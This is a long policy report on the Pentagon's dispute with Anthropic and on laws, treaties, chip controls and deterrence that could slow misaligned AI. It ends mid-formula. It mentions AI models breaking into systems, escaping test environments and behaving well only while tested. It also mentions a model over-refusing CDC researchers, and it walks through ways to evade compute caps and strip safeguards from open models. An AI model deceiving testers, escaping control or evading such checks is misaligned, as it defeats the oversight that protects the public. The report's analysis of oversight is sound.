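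Two incidents supported the Pentagon's argument that Claude might fail during an operation, and neither involved a misaligned model. In the first, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, whose safeguards did not suit its work, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. In the second, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, but Anthropic later told the Pentagon that it had no objection.

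On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation stands unless Anthropic wins.

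### What the pressure does to other developers

Neither ruling changes how fast Anthropic may develop AI. The designation affects the time available mainly because other companies can see what Anthropic's limits cost it. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The losses could far exceed the value of the Pentagon's own contract because companies that work for the military may also have to stop using Claude.

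Seventeen former national security officials made a similar argument in a brief to the court. They warned that developers will be reluctant to set safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether even a cloud company that threatens to cut off service over an unpaid bill might now count as a supply chain risk.

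This could affect alignment work as well as usage limits. Anthropic had argued that it could not alter Claude once the military installed it. The appeals court answered that Anthropic still shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Suppose a developer finds that its newest model sometimes ignores instructions, so it withholds the model or trains it to decline some military tasks. If motives don't matter, good intentions would not protect the developer.

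The Pentagon would probably be more sympathetic to that developer than it was to Anthropic, since commanders don't want a model that ignores instructions. Military pressure is therefore likely to weaken limits on use more than it weakens alignment work. The main exception is the limit on autonomous weapons, which also protects against misalignment.

One company's refusal also did little to change what the military could buy. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within days. On May 1, the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry.

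Employees may restrain those suppliers more than Anthropic's example does. More than 100 Google workers asked for similar limits on the military's use of Gemini, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Some OpenAI and Google employees also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

### What secrecy hides

Developers often discover misaligned behaviour, such as Claude's break-ins, by reading records of what their models did. Anthropic could not do this for Claude on a military network. Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. If the model behaved strangely during a secret operation, the military would have to notice and decide to tell Anthropic. Otherwise, the next version might have the same fault.

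Giving Anthropic more access would create a new problem, because the Pentagon said it feared that an outside company could interfere with its systems. As a compromise, people with security clearances could review the records inside the military's network and tell the developer about faults without revealing the operation. Anthropic had a Top Secret clearance for this kind of work before the dispute.

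The public has also lost some information about who is responsible. In September, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Pentagon then changed the name of its Chief Digital and AI Office, which oversees Maven, to the Super Intelligence Office. The new name does not mean that the office has or is building superintelligence.

Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's website now names only two of its leaders. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven programme. This makes it harder for Congress and the public to find out about a failure, though it is not evidence that the office is hiding one.

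### Why slowing down looks like losing

Pentagon leaders talk about AI as a race. The Department of War's January strategy (2026) is headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". "Speed defines victory in the AI era," Michael said in a statement quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Officials who believe this are unlikely to welcome a delay by an American company, even one for alignment work. In the race model described earlier, that kind of rivalry reduces safety.

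The planned Autonomous Warfare Command also has tight deadlines. Hegseth proposed it on September 30 to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November 30 memo calls for the Pentagon to nominate a commander by January 7, 2027, and for the command to begin operating by October 1. Congress must approve a new command of this kind, but the memo says Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

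The command's stated mission is to build cheap unmanned systems in large numbers. A cheap drone has little room for the computing power that a frontier model needs, so buying more drones may do little to speed up frontier AI. The more immediate danger is battlefield error, in which a drone hits the wrong target. Misalignment would become a greater concern if the military let frontier models direct groups of drones.

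Kane and Chaudhry argue that military competition depends more on how widely an armed force can use a technology than on having the newest model first. They say the Pentagon lacks the trained staff and testing capacity to use the AI it already has. The Pentagon missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its main AI projects. If Kane and Chaudhry are right, a six-week delay in the next frontier model would barely set back the US military, which would still be learning to use the current ones.

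### What outsiders know about China's armed forces

There is much less public evidence about the Chinese military. Amodei wrote in his February statement that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The Pentagon had designated some of these firms as Chinese military companies. He also wrote that Anthropic had stopped party-sponsored cyberattacks in which the attackers tried to use Claude.

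If this is accurate, some firms that the Pentagon links to China's military were willing to use an American commercial model. It doesn't show whether the armed forces themselves used Claude or what they might have used it for. The cyberattacks were misuse, since the attackers wanted Claude to help them.

Americans know about the Pentagon's contracts and tests, and even some of its officials' emails, largely because Anthropic sued. China has no similar public record, so outsiders can't say with much confidence how its armed forces test AI, which models they rely on, or whether they press companies to remove limits. The lag between Chinese and American companies' public models doesn't show any of this. China's armed forces could also download Chinese open-weight models and run them without signing a contract that might later become public.

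The evidence that China's armed forces are a rival consists mostly of American officials' fears. Those fears can still shorten the time available, because a government that can't see what its rival is doing may assume the worst and speed up, and its rival may do the same.

### Testing and the need for reliable weapons

Commanders need weapons that follow orders, so they have a stronger interest in some parts of alignment than most customers do. In 2023, the Pentagon updated its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. Later that year, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks said, "Safety is critical because unsafe systems are ineffective systems," according to Joint Base San Antonio.

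The Pentagon also tests models before using them. Before it approved a new Claude model, its staff and outside cloud companies checked the model's security and gave it prompts that imitated real tasks. They compared its answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these tests. Unlike most customers, the Pentagon therefore had independent evidence and the power to reject a model worth a lot of money to its developer.

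Recent policy leaves less time for such tests. The January strategy requires the military to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. It also set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any testing rule not required by statute. In June, Trump signed a memorandum that made assurance one of its four main goals but, according to Kane and Chaudhry, provided no funding for it and didn't make any office responsible for it.

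If testing took 90 days instead of 30, the military would wait 60 more days before using a model in weapons, but the developer could keep training a successor during that time. Testing would slow the developer only if the developer needed the military's approval to continue, or decided to stop because of the results. Tests of behaviour also can't prove that a model has the right aims, because a misaligned model may behave well during testing.

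The Pentagon could use its contracts to ask AI developers for better evidence about misalignment. On October 20, the Pentagon gave its buyers standard contract language for getting information about AI models from suppliers, according to The Vanguard USA. The purpose was to enforce Trump's rules on political neutrality. Buyers could use the same method to ask how a developer checks for misalignment, or what unwanted behaviour its own tests have found.

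Two judges in the Anthropic case raised a concern that would justify such questions. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government accepts that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other such models, so replacing it with a competitor's model does not solve the problem.

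The military's interest in reliability could still fall short of what alignment requires. A commander may accept a cheap drone that fails one time in fifty, and a model can be reliable in every exercise but unsafe in an untested situation. War also makes it harder to wait. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed the harm to one company against court interference in AI supply "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

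### The power to restrain companies

The dispute showed that the US government can act against a frontier developer within days. Agencies began blocking Claude on the afternoon of Trump's order, and the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove it. A government could use power like this to gain time, for instance by refusing to buy from any company that trains more capable models without agreed precautions.

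The laws that Hegseth used would be poor tools for stopping a company from building misaligned AI. They control what the military and its suppliers buy, so Anthropic remained free to train new models and sell them to everyone else. Also, the law that the D.C. Circuit applied concerns what a person might do to a product, whereas a misaligned model does things that no person chose.

The larger obstacle is that the government wants the most capable models for itself. In April, while the designation was in force, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws. In May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". A government that depends on such models for its cyber defence has a reason to keep their developers moving quickly.

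## Ways to stop other developers from building misaligned AI

Voluntary agreements, laws, chip controls, treaties and threats of sabotage are among the ways to limit what developers build, whereas the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic was about what the military buys. How long each can delay misaligned AI depends heavily on which developers it covers. If a rule or a company's pause leaves some developers free to continue, the delay is at most the lead that the restricted developers had over the next one.

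A law that delayed every American company by two years would gain only about seven months if Chinese developers were seven months behind and kept working. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about misaligned AI, make a similar estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. They think a pact between the United States and China would probably last a couple of years if nobody enforced it in other countries.

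### Voluntary agreements

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
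- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and gets problems fixed.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and sees that the company acts on them.

The accord is relevant to alignment because the first layer covers accidents like the attack on Hugging Face. But a company that breaks its promises faces no legal penalty, and its own board makes the final decision. The companies also have no common auditor or test method, so for now two of them could pass quite different tests. They have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

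The accord doesn't bind Chinese developers, armed forces or anyone who modifies a published model. It also doesn't limit the pace of development, so it delays work only if an auditor finds a problem and the board decides to wait. Judging by the pauses of 2026, such a delay might last a few weeks.

A stronger voluntary agreement could conflict with competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei has suggested that governments host the discussions and grant limited exemptions for safety work, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*.

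Many people who build these systems doubt that companies will slow down unless others do too. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that automated AI research could move faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. It also says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

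They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which probably made it easier for so many competitors to sign. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. That has some value, since a developer is more likely to accept a limit if it knows that its rivals' senior staff also want one.

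### Existing laws

Laws can punish a company that would ignore a voluntary promise. The most relevant laws apply to models trained with a lot of computing power, which lawmakers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs.

| | EU AI Act | New York's RAISE Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the strictest duties | Training with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or a decision by the European Commission | Training with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by a company with over $500 million in revenue | The same as in New York |
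| Who receives reports or checks | The European Commission's AI Office | A new office in the state's financial regulator | The state's emergency services office |
| What a breach can cost | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later breaches | Up to $1 million per breach |

The EU law gives officials the most power. Developers of the largest general-purpose models must test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The risks listed in the law's preamble include losing control of a model because it is not aligned with human intent. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it.

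But these duties apply only if a company offers its model in the EU. A company that used a new model only for its own research might avoid them, even though much of the danger may come from internal use. The law also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It covers the most powerful open-weight models, but an order to withdraw one wouldn't delete copies people have already downloaded.

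New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, and California's SB 53 mainly require disclosure. Developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, within 72 hours in New York and usually within 15 days in California. California also requires developers to summarize the risks from using their models internally. Illinois's SB 315 also addresses frontier AI. A state can fine a company that does business there, but it has no power over the Pentagon or a Chinese laboratory with no American customers.

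The fines are small for the largest developers. A $3 million penalty is about what Anthropic pays SpaceXAI for 40 minutes of computing capacity. At Anthropic's revenue rate in the first half of 2026, the EU's 3% fine would come to nearly $1 billion a year, or nine or ten days of the same rent. A company that expected to win the race by breaking the law could afford either fine, but it would worry more about an order to withdraw its model from the EU, which has 450 million people.

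None of these laws requires a developer to wait a fixed time, so any delay they cause depends on what regulators find. They are more reliable as a source of information. If a company must report that its model escaped a test environment, legislators and rival developers can respond before a more capable model does the same.

### Amodei's proposed federal law

On November 30, Amodei proposed a law that would reach further into the companies. Earlier in the autumn he had asked for outside evaluators, cooperation between democracies and talks with China. Diario TI and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out his five new principles:

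1. A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test every frontier model for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, much as bank supervisors do.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait, and safety work is exempt.
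5. Models that pass certain capability thresholds may not go further until their safety and security have improved to match.

The government could block a release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The law would apply only to frontier companies. Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds and would have them set by a qualified agency such as CAISSI, the federal centre that tests AI models.

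This would fill the largest gap in the EU law, because officials could act before a model reached any customers. But it would not stop foreign laboratories, and it is unclear from the published principles how it would apply to models the armed forces trained for themselves. Blocking further releases would also come too late if a company had already published a model's weights.

### How long a waiting period would delay AI

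The fourth principle is the easiest to test with numbers. In the earlier example, a single 60-day wait set researchers back by only 12 days. But these setbacks add up, because each new model arrives later and then has to wait too. Ten such waits would set researchers back by 120 days.

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same organisation's model of how AI speeds up AI research. The table shows how much later three milestones arrive in these forecasts.

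| Wait | AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The two forecasts roughly agree, but that is weak confirmation because both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling. Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. For the longer wait, he also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, whereas Amodei would cover only significant ones.

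In Gould and Bostock's results, the first days of waiting delay superintelligence the most. A 14-day wait delays it by 2.6 days per day of waiting, and a 60-day wait by 2.1. The 60-day wait still adds up to a 126-day delay, about a third of the extra year that Amodei hoped for in September. Lifland calls the waiting period promising and would make it longer. He is less impressed by Anthropic's six-week delay in pre-training. In his model, it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

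Someone would also have to check that companies waited. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that a developer send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights. The waiting period starts when the auditor receives it. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so the developer can't register one model and then use a better one in its place.

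A developer might instead try to avoid the rule by improving its models in steps too small to count. annawang's version prevents this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait. If a 5% improvement triggers the rule, three 2% steps would together trigger it. The auditor could also let a developer use a named model early in an emergency, such as when it is needed to stop another model that is already doing damage.

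A hash can't reveal a model that the developer never registered. Finding such a model would take records of what the company's chips were doing, or an evaluator inside the company who noticed researchers using an unfamiliar model. The fourth principle therefore depends on the third.

The fifth principle is harder to apply. Regulators would have to decide whether a model's safety had improved enough, and current tests can't show whether it has. Lifland thinks disputes over such judgments are unavoidable, but he still wants the government to have the power to block a model. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power that companies may spend on AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure alignment. But the cap is the same however safe a company's models are, so it gives the company less reason to make them safer.

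### OpenAI's limits and the trouble with perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose limiting how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also propose that developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

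They justify the first principle by arguing that something far beyond people's understanding may be beyond their control "even if we succeed in building perfectly aligned AI", which is an unusual argument for an AI company to make. On this view, even company A from the opening example should accept a limit.

They would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the text has *n* pieces and the model gave the correct pieces probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*, its perplexity is

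exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *pₙ*) / *n*)

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely pieces each time. Lower perplexity is better, and the measure suits a shared standard because it takes little compute, changes smoothly as models improve and doesn't run out of hard questions. Amodei welcomed it as a step towards a common measure, according to Diario TI.

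But developers cut text into pieces differently. If two models predict the same passage equally well, but one cuts it into 1,300 pieces and the other into 1,000, their perplexities might be 7.4 and 13.5. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of pieces would fix this. Companies would also need to agree on a secret text, since a model can memorise a public one.

A more serious problem is that perplexity measures what a model learns in pre-training, while much of what makes an agent dangerous comes later. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A limit on perplexity alone would miss that improvement, so the standard's other tests would matter most where it needed to be strict.

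It is also unclear how perplexity could show how smart a model is "relative to people". In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next piece of text than even a small version of GPT-3. By that comparison, AI overtook people years ago, when it was still far less useful than people for most work.

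For the first threshold, OpenAI would require evidence of monitorability, meaning that people can follow what a model is doing and why. This is sensible because monitoring may catch a misaligned model even when nobody can prove that another model is aligned. But the companies would agree on the standards among themselves, and Diario TI notes that the proposal gives the government no specific role. If a company refused to take part or crossed a threshold early, the others could only object. The proposal could gain anywhere from no time to years, depending on where the companies set the thresholds and whether Chinese developers accepted them.

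### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics have long suspected leading AI companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, when they ask for regulation. A $20 million safety audit is a small expense for a company with $30 billion in revenue, but it could put a start-up out of business. Companies that agree to limit how fast they develop AI could also use the agreement to avoid competing.

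Amodei acknowledged the accusation in his September essay, and his November proposals partly address it. They exempt smaller companies and would let states go further than federal law in most areas. Companies would still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had followed every rule. A company seeking a lenient law for itself would be unlikely to ask for that liability. The waiting period would also most disadvantage whichever company was about to have the best model, which might be Anthropic.

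The critics' best evidence is Anthropic's lobbying. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic drafted a bill, which became known in October, that would have overridden state laws. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's position a month later. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI said that Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight, regardless of what it writes in its essays. Others doubt that the company wants to slow down. When Anthropic called in June for a global way to slow or pause AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he thought Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead".

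The suspicion is reasonable, but it is a better reason to examine a bill's text than to reject regulation. A rule can help Anthropic and still stop a careless rival from using an untested model. The suspicion applies most strongly to standards that companies set among themselves, and least to an independent regulator that can block the largest companies first.

Mowshowitz supports both the stronger state laws and continued liability. He adds that liability isn't enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned, as in the earlier example of a developer that ignores a small chance of a huge disaster.

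### Control of chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. That gives governments something physical to control. The United States restricts exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The rules apply to chips above certain performance limits. The Department of Commerce enforces them, and a company that breaks them can face heavy fines or lose its right to export.

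Amodei wants Congress to pass three more bills, which Mowshowitz also supports. The Chip Security Act would require ways to confirm where exported chips are, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act would push allied countries to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment. Amodei also wants to limit Chinese developers' remote access to data centres abroad, since a company can train a model on chips it never imports. New US rules on remote access have led Nvidia to suspend shipments to Southeast Asia, according to Diario TI.

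Export controls on their own gain no time if an American company would be first to build a dangerous system anyway. The controls become useful when a domestic law slows the Americans too. Suppose the law delays every American developer by 12 months and Chinese developers are seven months behind:

| Measures | Time gained |
|---|---|
| Chip controls that slow Chinese developers by four months | 0 months |
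| The domestic law | 7 months |
| Both | 11 months |

Export controls can't restrict chips that are already in China or that Chinese companies make themselves. Someone who starts from an open-weight model also needs far fewer chips. China's government may see the controls as an attempt to win the race, which could make it less willing to sign an agreement. Amodei wants both the controls and an agreement, which is consistent if the controls get China to negotiate, but not if they persuade China's leaders that American talk of safety is a trick.

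### The MIRI team's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues have written the most detailed plan for stopping all developers. They expect alignment to remain unsolved when developers can first build superintelligence, so their proposed treaty would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. They don't expect governments to accept the treaty soon, but they want a text ready in case leaders become alarmed.

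The United States and China would start the treaty and sit on an Executive Council that runs it. They would then use offers of security and access to AI infrastructure, or sanctions if necessary, to persuade other countries to join. Limiting the number of governments that must approve a change would let the council respond quickly to new technology.

The treaty's central rule depends on the amount of computing used to train a model:

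- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is forbidden.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval, and inspectors monitor the run.
- Below 10²² FLOP, a developer needs no permission.

These limits are low. The ban starts at a tenth of the level that triggers the EU's strictest duties. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so nobody could lawfully train another model like it. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model needs. The council could change the figure later.

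To enforce the limits, the coalition would have to find the world's AI chips. Intelligence agencies and police would use sales records, mandatory reports, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to tell whether chips were training new models or running existing ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do part of this work.

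The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods let developers build equally capable AI with less computing power. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Governments would interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would check that the medium-sized training runs used only approved methods.

People could keep using existing AI models. The treaty would also exempt safe, specialised systems, such as software for self-driving cars. The restrictions on general AI could end once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years and experts agreed that their methods worked on superintelligence. The drafters would also want protections against misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to continue development.

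If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions. They could then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt its work. Judging by the comparisons with arms control, these means might include sabotage.

### Testing the treaty's weak points

A developer could carry out a training run that legally needs approval on a cluster too small to require inspection. If each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, roughly half its top speed at low precision, sixteen of them would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. A hundred hidden clusters of this size could together reach 10²⁴ in a week, though coordinating them over the internet would slow them down considerably. These runs are still small by the standards of frontier developers, so they are a serious danger only if training methods improve.

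Methods have been improving quickly. The paper cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If building a dangerous system takes *C* operations today and the requirement shrinks by a factor of *r* each year, it reaches the treaty's limit after

ln(*C* / 10²⁴) / ln *r* years

In the next table, *C* is 10²⁷, an invented figure. The last column adds one breakthrough as large as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to the paper, the transformer brought a 7.2-fold saving.

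| Yearly improvement in methods | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | With one large breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times, as in the past | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 times, if the research ban works fairly well | 17.0 | 12.2 |

The chip limits would therefore not last for decades without the research ban. But the research ban is the hardest part to verify, since a researcher can work out an idea on a whiteboard, and a useful result may fit in an email. The council could lower the limits as methods improved, but only if it knew about the improvements.

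Open-weight models make this problem worse because people can train them further with little compute. Even on H100s, refusal training like that in Huang and colleagues' study would use less than a thousandth of the compute that requires approval, and the same amount of training could remove safeguards.

The treaty also permits existing models to keep running, which is safe only if none of them can do much of the work of AI research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once such a model exists, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be more intrusive. METR's findings about Anthropic suggest that AI was already speeding up research considerably in 2026, mostly by assisting people. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra now has a "high" rating for self-improvement. The drafters said their plan would be sufficient if governments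 implemented it at the time of writing, but it may already need stricter rules.

A government could also leave the treaty, which keeps data centres intact so that people can go on using AI. This makes the treaty easier to accept, but it also makes it easier to break. A country that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in less than four months. Other governments would have that long to notice, agree on a response and carry it out. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that dismantling the chips and the factories could lengthen this to a decade or more.

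Unlike the EU law, the treaty is meant to cover armed forces, but secret military projects would be the hardest to inspect. The paper says that large secret state facilities probably don't exist yet but may appear as governments realise what is at stake. Governments would also fear that inspectors might steal information from their most sensitive sites.

The drafters concede that officials could abuse the power to track chips and interview scientists, but argue that the present course is worse because between one and ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close. If it turned out to be impossible or many decades away, the world would have accepted the surveillance and given up useful technology for much less benefit.

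I think most readers would say the worst weakness is that no government has agreed to any of this. Among the technical problems, improvements in methods and secret state projects look the most serious, because small hidden clusters and modified open models become dangerous mainly when methods improve. Even a treaty with gaps could gain more time than any other measure here, since it covers the developers who would otherwise catch up.

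### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Governments may also restrain each other without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a situation called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which no country tries to gain lasting dominance through AI because each expects its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals would do so because they would be in danger whether the project succeeded or lost control of its AI.

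Sabotage could start with spying, then escalate to spoiling a training run from inside, cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bombing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. They recommend that countries make the steps of escalation clear to each other and build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

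Deterrence can influence foreign developers and armed forces that no domestic law covers, and it doesn't require trust. It could in principle last as long as the threats remain believable. But it can't stop someone from modifying an open-weight model on a few computers. It also does little to restrain a careless domestic company until a foreign government notices.

Intelligence agencies would have to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary AI development, and the two may look alike from outside. Suppose that one large project in 20 is a real bid, and that the agencies flag 80% of the real bids and 10% of the ordinary projects. Among 1,000 projects, they would flag 40 real bids and 95 ordinary ones. If every flagged project were attacked, about seven in ten attacks would hit the wrong target, and each attack could start a war. A government that feared such attacks might also put its data centres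 underground, which would make the next mistake more likely.

Inspections would reduce these errors, so deterrence works better alongside an agreement than in place of one. Deterrence also addresses attempts to gain dominance more directly than it addresses misalignment, so a rival government may not attack a project that looks commercially ordinary but has an undiscovered dangerous flaw.

### Talks between the United States and China

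By December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had begun to talk about AI, but their announcements fell far short of a treaty. After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in September, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The Americans called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The next exchange was due by November. On November 30, Amodei praised the reporting channel and the encouragement of further cooperation.

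Governments use a hotline after something has gone wrong. It could stop one government from mistaking a runaway American or Chinese AI agent for a deliberate attack, which would matter a great deal if the countries were also threatening to sabotage each other. But neither side has to report an incident, nobody checks the reports, and the hotline doesn't directly slow development.

A limit on training would need much stronger checks. Amodei has said that any agreement with an authoritarian government must address the risk that the government will secretly break it, according to NDTV Profit. In its June proposal, Anthropic pointed to treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, Scientific American reports. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union let each country's inspectors visit the other's bases and watch it destroy missiles. It lasted until 2019,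 when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of secretly building a forbidden missile. AI would be harder to inspect in one respect, because the same chips can run a permitted model one day and train a forbidden one the next.

Lifland thinks Amodei relies too little on cooperation with China. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China's leaders insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume development only as fast as it needed to avoid losing, while trying to slow China down.

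Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He also believes that careful developers can build it safely. The disagreement is therefore partly about China and partly about how hard alignment is. If alignment takes only a year or two to solve, an American law and a modest lead might provide most of the time needed. If it takes ten years, no American law can provide enough time without China's cooperation. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, wrote in his comment on the employee statement that pacing "works only if it is done internationally", and warned that doing it badly could make things worse.

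## How alignment research and prevention work help and hinder each other

Laws and treaties that slow AI development depend on alignment research. Inspectors need tests that distinguish dangerous systems from safe ones, and the extra time is valuable mainly if researchers use it to make AI safer.

### Tests and time

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes technical work that might stop someone from building or releasing a misaligned system, even though it would not make any system more aligned. Interpretability research could reveal that a model is deceiving its testers. Evaluations test whether a model has dangerous abilities and tends to use them. Researchers also deliberately build misaligned models, called model organisms, to study how they fail and to show those failures to policymakers.

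Without tests that can tell safe AI systems from dangerous ones, governments have to rely on limits they can measure, such as caps on chips, which hold back both.

The value of extra time depends on how much researchers learn in it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that have automated the engineering side of AI research and are racing towards AI that is better than human scientists in every field. The danger at any moment is

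(*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*)

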